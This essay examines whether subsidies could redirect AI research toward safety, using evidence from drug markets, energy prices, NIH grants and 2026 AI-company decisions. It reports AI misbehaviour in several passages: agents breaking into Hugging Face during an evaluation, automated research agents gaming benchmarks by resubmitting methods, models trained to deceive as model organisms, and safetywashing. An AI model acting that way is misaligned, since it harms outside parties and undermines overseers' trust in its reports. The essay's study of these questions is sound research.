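She found no clear effect on animal tests or patents, which come earlier in development, but this isn't strong evidence that there was none. Her main estimate is an extra 0.1 animal tests a year for each disease, but the margin of error includes increases of up to about 0.45, which would nearly double the average number.

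In 2006 Medicare began subsidising prescription drugs through Part D, which greatly enlarged the market for drugs that older people use. According to Dubois and colleagues, Blume-Kohout and Sood found that a market 1 percent larger brought 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. But *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Part D began. Customer demand seems to affect the work closest to a product first, and may never have much effect on earlier research. If AI works the same way, buyers who want safer products would pay for testing and finishing known methods, but someone else would have to fund the search for new ones.

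### Fuel prices and past patents

Energy prices give economists another way to test the theory. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears got much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after two oil shocks, its price barely changed and its efficiency improved greatly. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, whose finding Acemoglu and Linn cite, attribute the change to higher energy prices.

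Most later studies use patents. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review many of them, beginning with David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002). Popp measured the share of American patent applications from 1970 to 1994 that went to each of 11 energy technologies, including solar panels and heat pumps. The elasticity of a technology's share with respect to energy prices was 0.03 to 0.06 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run. Doubling energy prices would therefore raise that share by 2 to 4 percent at first and by about 27 percent eventually, with more than half of the increase in the first five years.

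The main weakness is that every technology in Popp's data faced the same energy price in a given year. Anything else that changed that year, such as a new research programme or a recession, could have caused some of the effect.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), a study of the car industry. Fuel prices and taxes differ by country, and carmakers sell in different mixes of countries. The researchers used each company's older patents to estimate where it sold its cars, then calculated the average fuel price its customers faced. A rise in French fuel tax, for example, matters more to a company that sells mostly in France.

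They found that when a company's fuel price rose by 10 percent, its patents for clean engines (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) rose by about 10 percent and its patents for combustion engines fell by about 5 percent. Patents that made combustion engines more efficient rose by about 3 percent. Higher prices therefore moved some research toward replacing combustion engines and some toward improvements that would keep them in use. In AI, a tax or liability rule aimed at unsafe systems might lead companies to patch those systems as well as look for safer designs.

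The study also found evidence of path dependence. Companies that had filed more clean patents in the past were more likely to file new ones. In the researchers' simulations, path dependence widens the gap between clean and dirty knowledge if nothing changes, but it also means that a smaller increase in fuel prices is enough for clean technology to catch up.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a carmaker files four dirty patents for every clean one. If only fuel prices mattered, the elasticities above imply that fuel would have to cost about 2.5 times as much before the company filed equal numbers. Now suppose that doubling its stock of clean patents relative to dirty ones also raised its new clean filings by 23 percent relative to dirty ones. Fuel would then have to cost only about 1.9 times as much, because each year's clean patents would make the next year's easier, although the company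 would take years to reach an equal split. (The starting ratio and the 23 percent are invented for illustration and don't come from the study, and the elasticities may not hold for such large price changes.)

Customers' values can redirect research, much as fuel prices do. In another study of the car industry, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues found that companies did more clean research when consumers cared more about the environment, especially where competition was intense. They estimate that the changes in values and competition between about 2000 and 2010 had the same effect on innovation as a 40 percent increase in fuel prices. In models of an AI race, competition makes developers less careful. The car study suggests that competition can also push companies toward safety, provided that customers can tell which products are safer and care about the difference.

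Europe's carbon price provides further evidence. Since 2005, the European Union has made large industrial plants pay for their emissions through a market in permits. The rules cover a steel plant, for example, only if it can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour, so one company can be regulated while a similar competitor is not. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares regulated companies with similar unregulated ones in the same country and industry. The regulated companies filed about 30 percent more low-carbon patents than they would have without the scheme. The comparison can't show how much the scheme affected unregulated companies, including those that design clean equipment for others to buy.

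According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, the evidence is clear and unambiguous that energy and carbon prices encourage clean innovation. They helped write some of the studies they review, but other researchers report similar results for other countries and industries. The studies share the weaknesses of patent data. Inventors patent only a small proportion of their inventions, and some patents are worth far more than others.

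### What it costs to move a scientist

A price or a larger market changes the reward for everyone, but the main policy in the clean and dirty model is a direct payment for research. There is little good evidence about such payments. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a count of 1,700 papers on direct funding for innovation, only 42 of which used rigorous statistical methods.

Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small companies that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with those that just missed them. Winners filed more patents, were more likely to survive and attracted more venture capital. The grants increased clean innovation but had no measurable effect on natural gas and coal technologies, probably because companies in those fields could already raise money. A grant to an AI safety start-up might therefore fund research that wouldn't otherwise happen, whereas the same grant to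 a leading AI company could pay for work it would have done anyway.

To redirect research, grants must also lead scientists to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied scientists who could apply to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used text-comparison software to measure how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied.

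Scientists mostly applied for topics they already worked on. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that money influenced their choices, but far less than a topic's similarity to their existing work. To make a scientist equally willing to take on a topic one standard deviation less similar, the NIH would have to offer four times as much funding, after allowing for the chance of winning. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

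That step is smaller than it sounds. In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The step is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV. Myers's 2019 article, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, reports that scientists would expect about $4 million for a 30 percent change in what they study, much more than the NIH's common grants provide.

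The estimate may overstate the cost for an average topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted grants partly to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists probably find those topics less attractive. He also finds that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because they seem to attract more productive scientists. He still treats the cost of changing direction as large. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) cites his earlier paper and a newer study by Baruffaldi and Gaessler on this point.

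Some of the cost of changing research topics comes from laboratory equipment, since a single piece often costs more than $100,000. Equipment should add less to the cost in AI, where researchers can use the same chips for a new topic. But expertise, reputation and personal interest also keep scientists on their current topics, and these matter in AI too.

If AI researchers are at all like the scientists in Myers's study, a safety subsidy will mostly attract people whose work is already close to safety. They are the cheapest to move, but their research may change little beyond its label. Paying students to enter safety research before they specialise could achieve more for the same money. Myers's study doesn't test this, because it covers scientists who have already published.

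### Which changes lasted

In the clean and dirty model, a temporary push has a lasting effect only if it carries a technology past the tipping point. Five cases from other industries give some idea of what happens in practice.

| Push | Did it end? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine policies | No | Clinical trials stayed high until the data end |
| Targeted NIH grants | Yes | Scientists drifted back within four to five years |
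| International limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | No, governments tightened them | Research on substitutes rose sharply |
| High fossil fuel prices before the shale gas boom | Yes | Clean patents fell relative to fossil fuel patents |
| Guaranteed prices for solar power | In part | Panels kept getting cheaper and sales kept growing |

The vaccine case shows that a permanent change in profits can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show what a temporary change does. The NIH grants come closer to testing that. Myers isolated their effect by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. Nobody sells the findings of basic research, so scientists had no market incentive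 to stay on the new topic when a grant ended. AI safety research that protects outsiders also lacks a market.

From 2000, Germany gave solar power a market by guaranteeing high prices to anyone who supplied solar electricity, and other countries adopted similar "feed-in tariffs". Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study of 19 European countries that found these tariffs increased solar patents. They also cite earlier work showing that broad support for renewable energy mainly helped wind power, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar power was further behind and needed its own support. A general subsidy for AI safety might likewise go mostly to the methods nearest to commercial use.

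Manufacturers, many of them in China, expanded to meet the new demand and learned to make panels much more cheaply. By the time European governments cut their tariffs in the early 2010s, panels were cheap enough to sell in many other places, and worldwide sales kept growing. This fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test, because other support continued, including US tax credits, and nobody can observe what solar power would have cost without the tariffs. The lasting change is also clearer in sales than in research, since patent filings for renewable energy fell in many countries after about 2012.

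In the shale gas boom, by contrast, new drilling methods made natural gas plentiful in the United States, and its price fell by more than half between 2008 and 2012. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, by Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous, reports that clean patents in electricity generation had been rising relative to fossil fuel patents but began to fall around the time of the boom. Cheap gas reduced emissions at first because it replaced coal, which is dirtier. In the paper's model, though, it also discourages clean research, which can delay the move to clean energy or prevent it permanently.

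Other events could explain part of the fall in patents. The boom overlapped with a financial crisis, the failure of a proposed American limit on carbon emissions, and a collapse in panel prices that drove some American solar companies out of business.

The reversal follows from the theory. Expensive fossil fuels had acted like a tax on the dirty sector, and clean technology had not yet overtaken it. When fossil fuel prices fell, research returned there. But this is weak evidence for a tipping point, because the same thing would have happened if inventors followed current prices and past research made no difference. A better test would be whether researchers stay, even when prices turn against them, with a technology that has already overtaken its rival.

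The 2012 equations suggest how far ahead it would have to be. Suppose clean technology is 5 percent more productive than dirty technology, so research stays clean without a subsidy. A discovery like shale gas then makes dirty technology 10 percent more productive overnight. Clean technology is now about 5 percent behind, and at ε = 3 all the scientists leave. If it had been 20 percent ahead, they would have stayed. At 2 percent progress per period, a government would have to pay for seven more periods to build that larger lead. (These figures come from solving the model with simple values and don't appear in the shale gas paper.)

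The same could happen to safer AI designs. If a subsidy ended as soon as they had caught up, one breakthrough in less safe designs could put them behind again. Natural gas also suggests that a cheap fix that made less safe systems somewhat safer could reduce harm now but take away the market for designs that would be much safer later.

A modest push can also last if the research it prompts makes stricter rules easier to accept. Governments began to limit ozone-damaging chemicals in 1989 under the Montreal Protocol. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study by Eugenie Dugoua (2020), who compared patents on substitutes for these chemicals with patents on similar molecules that the protocol didn't affect. Patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the others. The new substitutes made it cheaper to comply, so governments could later agree to stricter limits, and the rules sustained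 the market for substitutes. A rule requiring AI companies to protect outsiders might become stricter in the same way if early research made that protection cheap.

### What carries over to AI

In all of the market studies, customers pay for the product, or governments and insurers pay on their behalf. The studies are therefore most relevant to safer designs that do the same job and to safety that customers value as part of the product. They give little reason to expect a market for protecting people who aren't customers, unless a law creates one.

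The size of the response also affects what a tipping point would look like. In the clean and dirty model, every researcher moves as soon as the other field pays slightly better. Real industries respond more gradually. In the earlier AI example, the less safe designs sell about six times as much as the safer ones, so in the model no researchers work on the safer designs. If research were proportional to sales, as Acemoglu and Linn's estimate suggests, the safer designs would keep about 14 percent of researchers. If the elasticity of research with respect to sales were 0.23, they would keep about 40 percent.

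A weak response therefore makes lock-in less severe, but it also makes a subsidy less effective. In this example, a subsidy of about five times the profits from safety research would split researchers evenly, which only stops the gap from growing. Moving 60 percent of researchers to the safer designs would take a starting subsidy of about 36 times those profits at an elasticity of 0.23, but about 9 times if research were proportional to sales. Nobody has estimated this elasticity for AI. The drug figures also count new products rather than researchers, so they can only illustrate how much the required subsidy depends on the elasticity.

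Response times in other industries are a poor guide to AI. Energy researchers consider a response within five years quick, but if less safe AI designs improved by 20 percent a year while safer ones stood still, the gap between them would grow by a factor of about 2.5 over five years. AI companies may respond faster because they don't have to build power stations or wait for long clinical trials, but studies of other industries can't show how much faster.

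Drug companies can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed evidence that it works, so a larger market for treatments mostly rewards drugs that work. Most AI developers don't face a similar check, and customers often can't tell whether an AI system is safe or only looks safe. Without such a check, a larger market for AI safety could attract research that makes systems more reassuring without making them less dangerous.

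## What is observed in AI research itself

Studies of drugs and energy can only suggest how AI researchers would respond to a subsidy. The direct evidence is counts of safety research, studies of what companies choose to work on, and a few cases in which a company promised or moved resources to safety.

### How much research is about safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, puts safety at about 2 percent of AI research. The group counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety output roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew quickly too. These numbers are estimates, because the group used a very broad definition of safety and a machine-learning model that sometimes mislabels articles.

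*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher share. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 (about 12 percent) were about safety or reliability. The study covered only leading companies and universities, focused on a newer kind of AI, and counted reliability research as well as safety research.

Counts of people are even less certain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety that year, with another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made a self-described intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noted that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upward, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

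In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly counted safety staff at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had counted 15. OpenAI probably didn't hire that many safety researchers in a few months, so most of the difference must come from different definitions of safety staff.

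Compute is a more direct measure of what a company gives up for safety. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety used about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives 6 to 12 percent for safety monitoring, but it seems to mix in the separate 12 percent that went to AI-driven research. Gan's baseline gives safety about 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's figure for that week.

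| What someone counted | Safety's share | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research articles (ETO) | About 2% | 2018–2023 | Very broad definition, some mislabelled articles |
| Generative AI papers (Strauss and colleagues) | About 12% | 2020 to early 2025 | Includes reliability |
| Staff at four companies (Olson, as summarised by Mentat) | About 3.4% | March 2026 | No common definition of a safety job |
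| Anthropic's research compute (EconoTimes) | About 6% | One week in July 2026 | The company's own estimate |

These figures measure how much work goes into each field now, not the technology gap. A field with few researchers could be close behind or very far behind, depending on how hard its problems are.

They do give a rough check on the idea that safety is mainly part of the product. If safety kept getting 6 percent of the research effort, it would have to be about 16 times as productive per unit of effort to keep up with capabilities. (This comes from the long-run condition in the 2012 climate model and isn't a published estimate for AI.)

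It is also unclear whether safety's share of AI research is rising or falling. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety staff is growing by 21 percent a year, and a commenter thought the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent. If it grew by 35 percent, the number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher would double in a little over six years. But safety papers have become much more common at the main machine-learning conferences since 2019.

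### What companies study without a subsidy

For a funder, the topics companies neglect matter more than the total. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts by topic the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 about interpretability (trying to explain what happens inside a model), 10 about making models robust in unusual situations, and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities.

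The remaining 11 papers covered everything else. Two were about safety by design, which means developing new kinds of systems that are safe because of how they work, for example with a formal proof that they will behave in certain ways. One was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to deceive people or otherwise misbehave in order to study this behavior. The companies published nothing on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or on how to use a system safely when it may be working against its developer.

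Because companies keep some research secret, Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stood to gain from each topic. Safety work can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult someone. They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design, and concluded that these topics might progress slowly without outside money.

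This pattern is roughly what directed technical change would predict. Companies did most of their published safety work on topics that benefit customers. About 3 percent of the papers were on safety by design, the topic closest to developing safer designs that could replace less safe ones. A temporary subsidy has the best chance of a lasting effect when it supports such designs. However, the companies' founders and staff may also have chosen topics because they cared about them, and Delaney and colleagues left such motives out of their analysis.

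Their forecast was partly wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a model-organism study in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to identify it. This kind of research protects a company from being deceived by its own models, so its value to the company may have grown as the models became more capable. A list of neglected topics can therefore go out of date within a year or two.

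Later studies also show companies shifting their attention between topics. Strauss and colleagues found that company research focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems that arise in use, such as bias. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used an AI model to classify 378 publications from three companies based on their titles. The share classified as safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic.

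Readers found serious problems with Finke's analysis. He had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment site, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with chatbots. One commenter added that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Published work can therefore show which safety topics a company favours, but not how it divides its effort between safety and capabilities.

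Companies also write only a small part of the public literature. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, the ten most active companies appear on fewer than 1,800 safety articles, about 3 percent of the total. Universities write much of the rest, and their researchers respond more to grants and journals than to sales.

### How human feedback reached every chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known spillover from safety research to capabilities. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, a model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised until that model gave it high scores.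 This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time.

OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, as did the rival assistants that followed.

The earlier examples of borrowing had safety researchers using knowledge from capabilities research. Here the knowledge went the other way, which can slow a subsidy for safer designs. In the earlier example of an eight-year subsidy, the safer designs would need 11 years to catch up if the work on them also improved the less safe designs by 5 percent a year. (The 5 percent is made up to show the mechanism.)

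Human feedback also only partly solves the problem it was developed to address. Delaney and colleagues explain that as a system becomes more capable, people find its answers harder to judge because they may not fully understand them. Companies have a commercial reason to keep improving feedback as long as this improves their products, but they have less reason to work on errors that neither they nor their customers can see.

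One famous success doesn't show how often safety research has this effect. People remember human feedback because it became widely used, so a fair estimate would also have to count the alignment methods that no company adopted.

### Benchmarks that reward capability

Subsidizing safety research requires some way to tell it from capabilities research, and benchmarks are an obvious candidate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well benchmarks do this by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore build a more capable model in the usual way and present its higher score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

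A funder that paid for benchmark scores could have the same problem. Suppose a government pays $1 million for each extra point on a safety benchmark. A safety project would add eight points, and a capabilities project with the same cost would add six as a side effect. The capabilities project earns $6 million from the government as well as whatever customers pay, so the company may well choose it. If the government paid only for points beyond what the model's general capability predicts, the capabilities project would get nothing. (The sums are invented.)

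Ren and colleagues want the field to define safety research by goals that can be measured separately from general capability. This would make a subsidy harder to abuse, but it could exclude useful work. Training on human feedback makes models more helpful as well as safer, so it might not have been funded under a strict version of the rule. The lack of a subsidy would matter little once companies are ready to pay for a method, but human feedback took about five years to reach that point.

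The correlation also doesn't mean that safety scores can improve only when capability does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, improved models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour with about half an hour of training per attempt. They rejected methods that clearly lowered general capability but not those that raised it, so this is only a partial test. However, half an hour of training is unlikely to make a model much more capable overall.

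### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. This resembles a temporary subsidy, but OpenAI provided it voluntarily and could cancel it.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had already secured and not of what it would get later. If the company's compute had doubled every six months, the promised amount would have been only 5 percent of the total after one year, and less than 0.1 percent after four. (This calculation uses the growth rate for training compute that Gan cites, not OpenAI's own figures.)

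The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI divided the remaining members among other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August.

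This case provides little evidence about whether safety research continues after a subsidy ends, because OpenAI apparently never provided most of the subsidy. It does show how weak an internal promise can be. Any compute the team used was unavailable for OpenAI's products, and nobody outside the company could check how much the team got.

### What the companies moved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made larger changes in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident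 it had additional safeguards.

A pause slows capabilities but does not itself redirect research. It helps safety only if people use the time for safety work, and the run that OpenAI held back in August went ahead within weeks. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, in the same week that David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest.

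On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next major model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

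That is a large shift for such a small field, since more than 100 people is at least a sixth of the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, although some of those who moved work on computer security, which the count mostly leaves out. The shift also happened quickly. The scientists in Myers's study needed much larger grants before they would change topics, but a company can reassign its employees at the same salary.

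The company's reasons for doing this aren't clear. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He might also have been thinking of customers, future laws or the company's reputation, and it's hard to separate these from concern about the danger itself. He did describe the delay as costly, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

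The move will be a useful test of whether such changes last. If the staff return to their old teams when training starts in January, both the push and its effect will have been temporary. If they stay, the company may see lasting commercial value in the work, or its leaders may just still want it done. Anthropic has said it would expect its compute figures to change if developers coordinated on pace, which suggests that its current allocation depends partly on what rivals do.

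### Grants for a limited time

Money from outside the companies mostly comes as grants with application deadlines. OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on superhuman systems, with applications due in February 2024, three months before OpenAI broke up its own team. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder later renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $40 million to technical safety research in a round with applications due in April 2025. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million.

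These are small sums even for a small field. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $40 million would pay 600 researchers for four months. No study seems to have followed the recipients of these grants the way Myers did for the NIH, so nobody knows how many continued in safety research after the money ran out.

Insurance could be a longer-lasting source of money for safety research. In other industries, insurers have sometimes paid for such research because fewer accidents save them money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with one specialised insurer that they own together. For as long as it covered the risk, the insurer would have a reason to pay for research that protects outsiders. According to the paper, such an insurer probably won't appear unless governments require the insurance.

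### Automated safety researchers

If AI systems can do safety research, a funder may be able to expand that research without finding more people. Anthropic tried this in an earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which its model Claude looked for ways to use weak AI models to teach stronger ones. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of problems, including deception, made-up facts, flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

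Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and shared the results. They could see their scores but not the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator also tested their methods on a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

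Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. These methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $128 over that time, whereas a person paid $150 an hour costs up to $1,200 for a single idea. (The totals are calculated from the hourly rates and leave out the cost of the chips used for training.)

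The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to improve, rather than as a direct contest.

The study also offers some evidence on whether AI systems could make their successors safer. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten known problems, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through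 lengthy further training on other tasks.

This suggests that some safety research can expand very quickly once someone has defined the problem and built a good test. But customers would pay to fix many of the ten problems, such as made-up facts and leaks of private data, so a subsidy might only replace private spending.

Chen and colleagues warn that safety could still fall behind capabilities. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than half an hour. Capabilities research may also get feedback more easily, because checking whether a system has finished a task is often simpler than checking whether it did so safely.

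Their agents also tended to use methods people had already published. On flattery, 98 percent of the attempts used versions of one known technique, in which a model learns from its own honest answers. In a single trial without the literature review, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. Cheap research of this kind may therefore improve existing approaches without producing the new ones a neglected field needs.

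Automation is most dangerous when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has this problem. Even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone, their work could contain systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, and a company could wrongly conclude that its next system is safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing problems with clear tests, but they still caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

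### The numbers nobody has measured

There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity of substitution between safer and less safe AI systems. Without one, the figures above can't show how large the technology gap is or how long a subsidy would have to last.

Anthropic's 6 percent shows how much depends on this number. The 2012 equations give the gaps in the table if all of the company's safety research went into safer designs, the rest of its research went into less safe ones, and research was proportional to sales. Neither the assumptions nor the results come from a published study, and real safety research is much more varied.

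| Elasticity of substitution | Technology gap implied by a 6% share | Years to close it if all research went into safer designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 3,800 | 46 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3 |

The last column is based on the assumption that safer designs improve by 20 percent a year. The same observation could therefore mean that a three-year programme is enough or that even a 40-year one is too short.

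Estimating the elasticity would require data on how customers choose between systems that do the same job but differ in safety, as the systems' relative prices change. Cloud companies that sell models from several developers have some of this data. But customers can respond to a difference in safety only if they can see it, and the results in *Safetywashing* suggest that many safety benchmarks mostly measure which system is more capable.

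The productivity of the two kinds of research is also unknown. Chen and colleagues measured what their agents could do for safety at a given cost, but not what the same agents could have done for capabilities. No one knows how much research would move to safety if safety became more profitable, how much each kind of research spills over into the other, or how quickly safety methods become outdated as models change. The companies could answer some of these questions from their own records. For example, if Anthropic published its safety share every month, outsiders could see whether it stays higher after training restarts in January.
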